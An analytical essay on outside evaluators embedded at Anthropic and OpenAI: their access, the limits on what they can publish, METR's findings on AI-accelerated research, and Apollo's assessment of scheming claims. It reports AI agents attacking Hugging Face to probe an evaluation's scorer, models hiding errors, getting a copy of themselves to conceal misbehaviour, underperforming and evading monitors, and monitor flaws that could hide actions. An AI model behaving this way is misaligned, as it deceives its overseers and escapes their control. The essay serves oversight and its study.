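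How dangerous this is depends on the company's procedures as well as on the model. Suppose a model tries to sabotage its work once in 10,000 tasks, and staff give it a million tasks a month. It will make about 100 attempts a month. If the company's monitoring catches 99% of them, about one gets through, but if it catches only 80%, about 20 do. Two companies using the same model could therefore face very different risks, and no test of the model alone would show which company was safer.

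In March 2026, METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and had found several new vulnerabilities, which questioning Claude through an API would not have revealed.

METR also ran a wider pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which it describes in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR assessed the risk that AI agents working inside these companies would pursue aims their developers did not intend. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning. METR stated that, except where it noted otherwise, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions. But the assessment covered only one month, from 16 February to 16 March. A company can change its models or monitoring soon afterwards, and evaluators who stay can notice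 such changes.

Training is harder to open to outsiders, because the records contain some of a developer's most valuable secrets. Apollo Research proposes that an independent evaluator check the sensitive material for scheming (a model covertly working against its developer's intentions) and publish only the conclusion. Apollo concedes that developers know their own training runs far better than any outsider could. But detecting scheming does not give a company much advantage over its rivals, so one specialist team could build up the expertise and use it at several companies, provided those companies agreed.

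Embedded evaluators still face the scientific problems of testing. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people could lose control of AI, told NPR that it is difficult to learn from a test how a model will behave in other settings. Embedded evaluators can partly avoid this problem by reading records of real work, as Anthropic did when it monitored Opus 4.6, though such records may contain few opportunities for serious sabotage.

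### From Amodei's pledge to the terms of access

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made his pledge in a 12 September essay that urged AI companies to improve their models more slowly. He supported embedding outside evaluators in the leading companies and named METR as a suitable one, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same kind of access, and his company signed agreements with four assessors for a pilot on 16 November, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

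The first embedded evaluator that Anthropic named was Accenture, a consulting firm whose AI business, Faculty, was to lead the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reported that Anthropic would pay for the work directly and that the two companies had announced a joint business group in December 2025. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter had asked developers to avoid evaluators with such ties. Anthropic acknowledged that nobody had settled the standards for evaluators' access, reporting and funding. It was also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money.

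METR is a nonprofit that takes no payment from developers, though they give it access to their models and tokens to run them. It was once reluctant to have its work described as oversight. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* says that METR should not be regarded as having audited GPT-4 or Claude, because those projects were informal pilots or research collaborations under confidentiality agreements.

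On 14 October, METR proposed terms for developers that give evaluators deeper access. It wanted private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access, according to Reuters. An employee who knows that a team skipped a safety check may not mention it in front of a manager. A report is much less useful if the company has already replaced the model it covers. If evaluators cannot disclose what a company withheld, readers cannot tell whether the evaluators found no problem or were unable to look for one.

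Publication had been the hardest part of the negotiations. Reuters reported that week that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. One person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more open. Another said that information a company considers crucial intellectual property can also matter for judging how dangerous its models are. For example, a new training method might be both a company's main advantage over its rivals and the reason its next model will be much more capable.

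### The arrangement of 15 October

Anthropic announced its terms the day after METR's proposal. The six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions about risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can publicly question these as long as it does not reveal the withheld information.

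Having evaluators work on the developer's computers should make leaks less likely. In August, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and had later probed its infrastructure, though it believed they had not obtained anything sensitive. But the developer could use these computers, like session logs, to follow the evaluators' work.

Accounts differ on the excluded material. Reuters listed customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture as off limits. A shorter report on CNA described similar categories, including "certain model architecture details", as grounds for redaction. The difference matters because evaluators can use material they aren't allowed to publish to reach a conclusion, but if they cannot read it, they may not know that their conclusion is wrong.

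Anthropic is developing three tiers of access, and METR is in the third:

| Tier | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| First | What a narrowly scoped investigation needs | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | No approval needed; evaluators can publicly challenge redactions |
| Third | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second tier |

SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models for biological risk, is in the first tier. It had already published a pilot review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, and in October it was reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August report. Anthropic would consider giving it more access and more freedom to publish afterwards.

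The August report covers events only up to 15 July, as thezvi noted in *Anthropic Risk Report*. The chapter therefore predates Anthropic's uncertain September decision about Mythos 5.1 and the higher biological threshold. SecureBio can check the company's reasoning about earlier models, but someone else may have to examine the September decision.

The first tier's main weakness is that the developer must approve a review before it is published. Suppose evaluators complete ten first-tier reviews, and four find serious faults. If the developer approved all six favourable reviews but only two of the unfavourable ones, 25% of the published reviews would report serious faults, compared with 40% of all the reviews. Readers would get too favourable a picture even if every published review were accurate. Anthropic may never use its power this way. A narrow review may involve hazardous biological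 details that should stay secret, but the second tier already handles these with redactions, so secrecy alone does not justify requiring approval for the whole report.

### Six people, chosen by the company

Global Security Mag collected reactions from security professionals the next day. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs wrote that six people cannot audit a frontier AI company. Anthropic had compared embedded evaluators to bank examiners, but Krell thought the comparison weakened Anthropic's case, because large banks have teams of resident examiners, rotating staff and processes that have been examined for decades. He expected the METR team to use most of its capacity keeping up with internal reviews, training records and incident reports, and to miss whatever it had no time to read. He wanted Anthropic to let in more evaluators as its models became more capable.

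Others were more enthusiastic. John Strand, who owns Black Hills Information Security, welcomed the arrangement as rare voluntary oversight and hoped it would become standard. Darin Fredde of Ridge Security thought evaluators were more likely to find what a company had overlooked if they could see how it reached its answers than if they only reviewed the answers.

Krell is right about an audit of the whole company, which would take years at the higher AI Assurance Levels, but six people can still answer a narrower question well. A single METR employee found new vulnerabilities in Anthropic's monitoring, although team size matters much more when a team reports finding nothing.

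The other main criticism, which experts raised with Reuters, is that Anthropic chooses who examines it, and this applies at any scale. METR's record offers some reassurance. In February, Anthropic published a report arguing that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker model it had, automating research and development. In May, METR (2026) published a review concluding that the report did not adequately support this claim, partly because of problems with its analytical rigour, and Anthropic still invited METR back.

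That shows Anthropic tolerated one critical evaluator, but another company might not. A better safeguard would be for someone other than the company's managers to choose the evaluator. At Anthropic, that could be the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which selects some of the company's directors and can request an outside review of a risk report. According to thezvi, the Trust had not requested one for the August report.

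### METR's first findings from inside Anthropic

METR's first large report from Anthropic's internal data appeared on 5 November. METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, because a rapid acceleration could produce dangerous abilities before anyone had prepared safeguards. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its Responsible Scaling Officer, stressed that this work was separate from the embedded evaluators and had begun well before the pledge. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement.

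METR staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training efficiency and computing power, staff numbers, internal surveys and documents on how much research AI was doing without help. They interviewed about 15 key employees on a wide range of subjects that excluded the most sensitive ones. In a few cases, Anthropic refused to provide relevant information. thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's account of all this at length. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

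The main published estimate uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. METR found that since October 2025 Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

The unreleased models were important to this result. Three of them had finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express. An earlier estimate in an Anthropic system card was about 1.7, and adding the newer internal models raised it to 1.9. thezvi points out that someone looking only at public models could still argue that progress had not sped up, apart from a jump at Claude Mythos.

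METR's overall judgement was less precise than the index. It thought Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice the earlier rate on well-specified tasks, but would not have been surprised if the multiple were 1.3 or 3. It also thought AI was probably responsible for most of the current acceleration, although other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, but it listed progress unrelated to AI assistance as a reason it might have overestimated AI's effect.

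Anthropic's employees gave a much higher figure for their own work. In informal polls and interviews, those using the company's most capable internal model reported being around 12 times as productive, on average, as they would have been without AI. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier for Mythos 5. People are poor judges of their own productivity, and METR found these reports hard to interpret. But even an accurate figure of 12 would be compatible with research going only twice as fast. If AI makes a share $f$ of the work 12 times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole speeds up by

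$$\frac{1}{(1-f)+f/12}$$

This equals 2 when $f$ is about 0.55. At that point, even an infinitely fast AI could raise the overall speed-up only to about 2.2, because people would still have to do the other 45% of the work at the old pace. Any further speed-up would require AI to take over some of that work. METR was told that most of the speed-up came from AI assisting researchers, with some signs that models would soon contribute more on their own.

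METR looked for other bottlenecks, such as shortages of data, new algorithms or computing power for experiments, and saw no evidence of a significant one in the next 12 months. It was not confident about this because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detailed information.

The baseline is also uncertain. METR acknowledged that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the later acceleration. If the early rate was 20% below normal, growth since October 2025 would be only about 1.5 times the normal rate (1.9 × 0.8). The index also favours tasks with checkable answers, and progress on vaguer work may be slower. There were also reasons to think METR's estimate was too low, including signs that some growth rates had recently risen again.

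### Comparing Anthropic's statements with its records

Anthropic said in its August risk report that AI was making its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the pace had doubled, according to Benzinga. METR's estimate was for October, so it does not directly contradict this. But METR also read a private version of the report and other unpublished data, and concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", KSL reported.

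This is probably the best evidence so far for giving evaluators deep access. An evaluator with access only to the models could have tested them for months without discovering that Anthropic's account of its own research was too cautious.

METR's published finding that Anthropic's safety report had understated a risk is also a better test of METR's freedom than the headline about doubled progress. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that month, and some investors may have welcomed the news that its research had accelerated. Anthropic had less reason to welcome the finding about its safety report.

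METR could not publish most of the evidence it considered most informative. It gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and under the terms of this assessment Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR kept the right to publish its general conclusions about risk and to disclose whether they depended on redacted material. It disclosed that they did, and added a table listing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German repost of METR's summary, includes METR's view that the redactions would leave the public relying on its judgement far more than was ideal for questions this serious.

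McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive and could help other companies accelerate, which would increase the risk that worried METR. The second argument is serious, but a company could use it to withhold almost any evidence of rapid progress, and outsiders cannot judge how much of the redacted material would have helped a rival.

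Apollo's proposal to publish only a conclusion would work for questions an evaluator can answer by checking records, but not for METR's question, which required much more interpretation. If an evaluator reports that a training run never rewarded a certain kind of answer, readers mainly need to trust that the evaluator checked the records properly. In METR's case, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible readings, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to combine it. Members of the METR team also disagreed with each other about parts of the assessment. Another competent team might have reached a different estimate from the same data.

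A second team with the same access as METR could check METR's judgement without publishing any secrets, as Brundage and colleagues suggest for audits. thezvi wanted Congress to subpoena the full report. Elected officials could then read it, although they would need expert help to interpret it.

The terms of 15 October are stricter as written, since they allow only narrowly defined redactions, which METR can challenge in public. The resulting report could still be similar if Anthropic treats the causes of its acceleration as part of the protected details of its models. METR's first report as an embedded evaluator will be a better guide to how narrow the redactions are in practice.

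The November findings may also affect Anthropic's safety policy. thezvi reported that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thinks Anthropic has already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of research. McCandlish, who makes the final decision on where Anthropic stands against the policy, promised that the company would publish its own analysis, including on that question, within weeks.

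## Evaluators inside OpenAI: the Hugging Face inquiry and the November 2026 pilot

OpenAI has controlled outside researchers more tightly than Anthropic now controls METR's team. In the summer of 2026, three researchers spent six days in OpenAI's offices studying why its agents had attacked Hugging Face. In September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's systems. The pilot that OpenAI announced in November gives four organisations narrower access, which the company says it expects to expand.

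### Six days with the Hugging Face records

The attack took place in July, while OpenAI was testing its agents' cyber abilities. OpenAI then let two METR staff and a Redwood Research researcher study what the agents had done and why. Mother Jones reports that they had only two days on site at first and came back twice, for a total of six days. Tomek Korbak, a member of OpenAI's safety team, has said he was their technical contact, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*.

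METR published the findings on 26 August. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, far more than the three researchers could read in the time available. If they had split the items equally and spent 30 seconds on each, the reading would have taken them about 24 eight-hour days, not counting the agents' written reasoning. They therefore relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the records, and acknowledged that these agents have "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote on X that the AI agents' analyses were often wrong, overconfident or very hard to understand.

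METR concluded that the attacking agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. If so, hiding the answers better would not have removed the reason for the attack. A developer would also have to train models not to leave a test to look for information about the scoring, or make sure they cannot.

The conclusion about motive is less certain than the count of messages. A researcher can check by hand how often an AI agent misreads a single message, but researchers have to infer motive from many messages, and one missing detail can change the inference. Different agents may also have had different aims, and Greenblatt admitted having no good methods for understanding what many agents are trying to do together. The researchers also worked from the records OpenAI gave them, so they could not tell whether other records would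 have supported a different explanation. Even so, the public had an outside account of a serious incident about six weeks after it happened.

METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August for a separate review of its monitoring system. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, they could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. They had an escort on site and used OpenAI's computers, which never left the premises. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the evaluators had agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose that it had done so. Readers therefore could not tell whether the summary was missing anything important.

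### Four organisations with different assignments

Altman made his promise on 12 September, in response to Anthropic's pledge. In its 16 November announcement, OpenAI offered assessors "some of the same internal resources our researchers use". It linked the pilot to its commitments under the White House Accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. thezvi points out that the company didn't mention Altman's promise.

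OpenAI chose Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The table combines OpenAI's descriptions of their work with press accounts of the terms.

| Assessor | Question | Main access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Could models covertly work against their developer's intentions, and would OpenAI notice? | Selected models and checkpoints, training records, monitoring systems, approved staff | Two reports |
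| METR | How did models misbehave in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and what did its monitors miss? | Samples of checkpoints, training and test attempts, and monitoring records from that run | Findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| Transluce | What do OpenAI's own alignment tests miss? | Models, safety documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved | Findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
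| Goodfire | What can a model's internals reveal about problems in training? | Internal models and systems | Some findings, though the work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Apollo's team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months. ITPro and Mother Jones give no length for the other three assessments.

METR can set its own priorities and keep revising its searches and experiments, but its assignment covers only one training run. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this was "less expansive" than the assessment METR had proposed in October. The two have also reached a preliminary agreement for METR to test the monitoring system again.

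Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, could help explain some of OpenAI's puzzling results. For example, GPT-6 Astra behaved well in OpenAI's honeypot tests but completed unrequested attacks in AISI's simulation. Transluce might find out why the honeypot tests missed this behaviour by studying how OpenAI designs them.

Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of how models work internally. Its main task is to help OpenAI monitor and debug training, which thezvi thinks looks a lot like contract work. This could make OpenAI's models safer, but it is a weaker independent check than an assessment meant mainly for the public. thezvi also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but an evaluator that might sell itself to the company it evaluates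 has a reason to stay on good terms with it.

### What would confirm or refute Apollo's four claims

Apollo's assignment is the most clearly specified of the four. It builds on the idea of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough. Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, sketched how a developer could argue that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe through scheming. In the pilot, Apollo will assess four claims about subversion, meaning a model's covert work against its developer's intentions:

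1. Training did not encourage subversion.
2. Strong evaluations and red-teaming do not bring it out.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. The reasoning behind it would be detectable.

To check the claim about training, Apollo Research has to find out what OpenAI rewarded. Apollo says such an assessment can examine, among other things, intermediate checkpoints, recorded training attempts, reward signals and the developer's response to warning signs. OpenAI has agreed to provide much of this for the selected models. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, Apollo will see relevant code and data, as well as the rewards and available reasoning from reinforcement learning.

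Reinforcement learning tends to make a behaviour more common if it earns more reward than the alternatives. Suppose honest work on a hard task succeeds 20% of the time and earns one point when it does. Covert cheating earns one point unless the grading program detects it, which it does 70% of the time. Cheating then earns 0.3 points on average and honest work only 0.2, so training encourages cheating even though the program catches most of it.

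If Apollo read only the attempts the program flagged, it would see only cheating that earned no reward and might wrongly accept the claim. It needs a random sample of all attempts, including those that looked successful. If covert behaviour earned more reward than honest work and became more common from one checkpoint to the next, Apollo would have strong grounds to reject the claim.

OpenAI has already published one finding that Apollo would need to explain. UA.News reported that during training, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions for its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. OpenAI may not have rewarded those notes, since a model can pick up a habit in other ways. But nobody should accept the claim for Sol without knowing where the notes came from.

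A single clear, repeatable case of subversion would refute the claim about evaluations. Confirming the claim is much harder because models may recognise that they are being tested. This evaluation awareness led Apollo to decline a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. Access to earlier checkpoints may help, since an early version of a model may be less suspicious than the finished one. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, mentioned being tested far less often early in its training. But an early version is a different model, and its good behaviour may not have lasted through the rest of training.

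The claim about internal use already looks false for one model. Before Sol's release, OpenAI told METR that the model had tried during internal use to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. That counts as subversion unless Apollo and OpenAI define the term very narrowly. The pilot's result may therefore depend on which models and periods it covers, and the agreement limits Apollo's access to specified models and periods.

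Records of real work are still useful because they can reveal failures that testing misses. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described failures during limited internal use that the company's tests before deployment had not captured. But a clean record is only as reliable as the monitoring behind it. If a monitor catches 80% of attempts and its misses are independent, it will miss all of three attempts less than 1% of the time ($0.2^3 = 0.008$). A flaw in the monitor, however, can make it miss all three. In their summer review, METR and Redwood found a flaw that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions. OpenAI says it has patched the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, though the two groups had not verified this. To judge older records, Apollo needs to know when each such flaw arose and when it was fixed.

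Apollo can test the claim about reasoning by telling a model to subvert a task and counting how often a monitor detects this from what the model writes. OpenAI has done something similar with Astra, which underperformed and evaded the monitors. This is direct evidence against the claim for Astra, but it may not settle the matter, because a model told to hide might reason differently from one that decides to hide by itself.

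If this claim fails, the evidence for the claims about evaluations and internal use also weakens. An assessor can recognise some subversion from a model's actions alone, but some actions, such as leaving a bug in a program, look much the same whether they are deliberate or mistakes. Apollo sensibly plans two reports, one covering all three claims and the other covering training.

### Apollo's principles and the access it accepted

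On 30 September, Apollo Research published its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations*, a framework based on assessing specific claims and publishing the results. In posts on the days before and after, it called for "persistent" access equivalent to an employee's.

The pilot follows the framework's two central ideas. Apollo has specific claims to assess, and each of its reports will set out its methods, conclusions and limitations, including the questions it could not assess. Four months is roughly four times the 20 business days in the European code, but it is hardly persistent access.

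Apollo did not get the same access as an employee. OpenAI can withhold information if providing it is technically infeasible, creates a security risk or threatens OpenAI's intellectual property, but it has agreed not to withhold anything merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo described the pilot as an ambitious first step towards broader rights to access and disclosure.

### Speaking to staff and publishing what they say

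Apollo can talk only to employees OpenAI approves, though Apollo can suggest candidates. If anyone else contacts Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people.

Requiring approval reduces the risk that an employee will reveal trade secrets to Apollo, which also tests models for OpenAI's rivals. But it also prevents most employees from approaching Apollo confidentially.

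Apollo also cannot publish what an approved employee says unless OpenAI formally attests that it is true or Apollo establishes it independently. For example, if an engineer says that a monitoring system stopped working for two weeks, Apollo can report the gap if it finds it in the logs. If the logs no longer exist, Apollo will probably need an attestation. OpenAI can decline to give one, but Apollo can then disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

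This rule makes sense because employees can be wrong about what happened in another team, and an attestation commits the company to a statement it might otherwise disown. But the rule works badly for things nobody writes down, such as pressure from a manager to finish a test quickly. Interviews are often the only way to learn about these.

### Whether OpenAI has a veto

OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including evidence for a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. This is a clear improvement on the summer review, when METR and Redwood could not independently disclose redactions.

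OpenAI therefore has no veto over Apollo's conclusions, but it effectively has one over some of the evidence, because it can refuse to confirm what an employee said, decline to approve a contact or withhold a document on security grounds. Apollo might conclude that training had encouraged subversion but be unable to publish the examples that convinced it. Readers would then have to rely on Apollo's judgement, as they did on METR's when Anthropic redacted its November report.

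The promise about unfavourable findings is also hard to enforce. A record of a badly designed reward might be embarrassing and commercially sensitive, and OpenAI could ask Apollo to remove it, citing only the commercial sensitivity. Apollo would know what was missing, but outsiders could not tell whether the request was justified.

Disclosure puts some pressure on OpenAI in such a dispute, but it does not settle who is right. A neutral referee who could read the disputed material would be better placed to decide. Casper and colleagues had already proposed a process for resolving disputes over access.

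Under its conflict-of-interest rules, Apollo Research keeps anyone with a financial interest in a company off the evaluation of that company, and it refuses work that would misrepresent its research. The rules don't address Apollo's own wish to be invited back. In January 2026, Apollo announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose. Future contracts may therefore matter more to it than to a nonprofit that takes no money from developers.

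According to Mother Jones, OpenAI can also in many cases approve each member of an assessor's team. People who will handle unreleased models need some screening, but a company could use the same power to keep out a persistent critic.

### What "employee-like access" would mean

Altman's phrase is ambiguous because OpenAI employees do not all have the same access, for instance to Astra's checkpoints. METR's October proposal suggests a sensible reading, that evaluators should ideally have the access to code and infrastructure that "an employee studying similar questions would typically have".

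By that standard, Apollo has fairly good technical access to the models the pilot covers. It can read code and training records, query checkpoints and run its own tests with OpenAI's computing power. The pilot's access to informal information is much weaker. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. She also thought that only two of the four assessors could talk to employees. That count may be too low, since OpenAI's announcement lists discussions with researchers and engineers among the resources it provides.

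Von Arx argued that employees help evaluators find their blind spots. An assessor who has never heard of a failed experiment will not ask for its records, even if the company shares documents freely. Access to Slack would also expose product plans, legal advice and private matters, so OpenAI has a reason to be careful, but it could exclude certain channels.

Korbak, the technical contact for the Hugging Face inquiry, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". He thinks embedded auditing will fail if the company hires auditors for a specific job instead of giving them an employee's access. That is too strong, because Apollo could learn a great deal about OpenAI's training from such a job. But Apollo would be unlikely to discover a serious problem in a model or department outside its assignment.

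Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, objects that the company dictates different terms to each assessor. Different questions call for different access, since Goodfire needs activations and Transluce needs test designs. The stronger objection is that OpenAI has the final say over much of what the assessors investigate. thezvi welcomes the pilot and thinks the four organisations are good choices, but agrees that the pilot does not meet Altman's commitment.

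Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, replied that the assessors were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. The company also told NPR that no standards exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

The industry had not agreed on a standard, and the playbook that OpenAI published in May covers how outsiders should run and report tests, not how much of a company they should see. But by November OpenAI could draw on Apollo's principles, METR's proposed terms, the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter and Anthropic's arrangement. Altman had also promised employee-like access without an industry standard, so the lack of one does not explain why the pilot offers less. The promise to deepen access is a more persuasive defence of a first phase, and OpenAI could make it credible by publishing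 what it plans to add and when.

### The October dismissals

On 1 October, OpenAI announced it had fired three researchers for mishandling "sensitive information". The violations included work involving an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*. The Wall Street Journal named the three as Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Early reports did not identify the information or the organisation, and the newspaper did not connect the firings to Korbak's role in the Hugging Face inquiry. Balesni and Korbak had both worked on the 2024 paper about safety cases for scheming, which Balesni led while at Apollo.

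The three published an open letter to OpenAI's board members and several of its safety committees. They asked the company to protect open discussion of safety and preserve its ability to monitor advanced models. They also warned that their dismissal could discourage colleagues from speaking about risks. They later said they were worried that OpenAI was retreating from its promise on embedded evaluators.

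OpenAI responded on 9 October in a statement that appears in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. The company said its investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the letter described, and that the firings had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. It added that it had never fired anyone for raising concerns and that many of its researchers already worked productively with outside safety organisations.

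Both sides could be partly right, because an employee can raise a legitimate concern and also break a confidentiality rule. OpenAI generally keeps employment matters private, so outsiders cannot judge whether the breach justified dismissal. Its remaining staff may not know exactly what the three did either. If they don't know which contact with an evaluator led to the dismissals, they are safest saying as little as possible.

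The effect on what evaluators learn could be large. Suppose five employees know that a team skipped a safety check, and each independently has a 30% chance of mentioning it to an evaluator who can talk to all of them. The chance that at least one mentions it is about 83% ($1 - 0.7^5$). If only one of the five is an approved contact, the chance falls to 30%, or to, say, 5% if that person has become nervous about speaking to the evaluator.

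OpenAI could reduce this problem with a written rule that lets staff talk privately with embedded evaluators, without prior approval, about the safety of the models under assessment. The attestation rule already prevents Apollo from publishing what employees say unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. The main remaining risk is that an evaluator passes secrets to a rival, and OpenAI already accepts that risk by letting Apollo read its code and training records.
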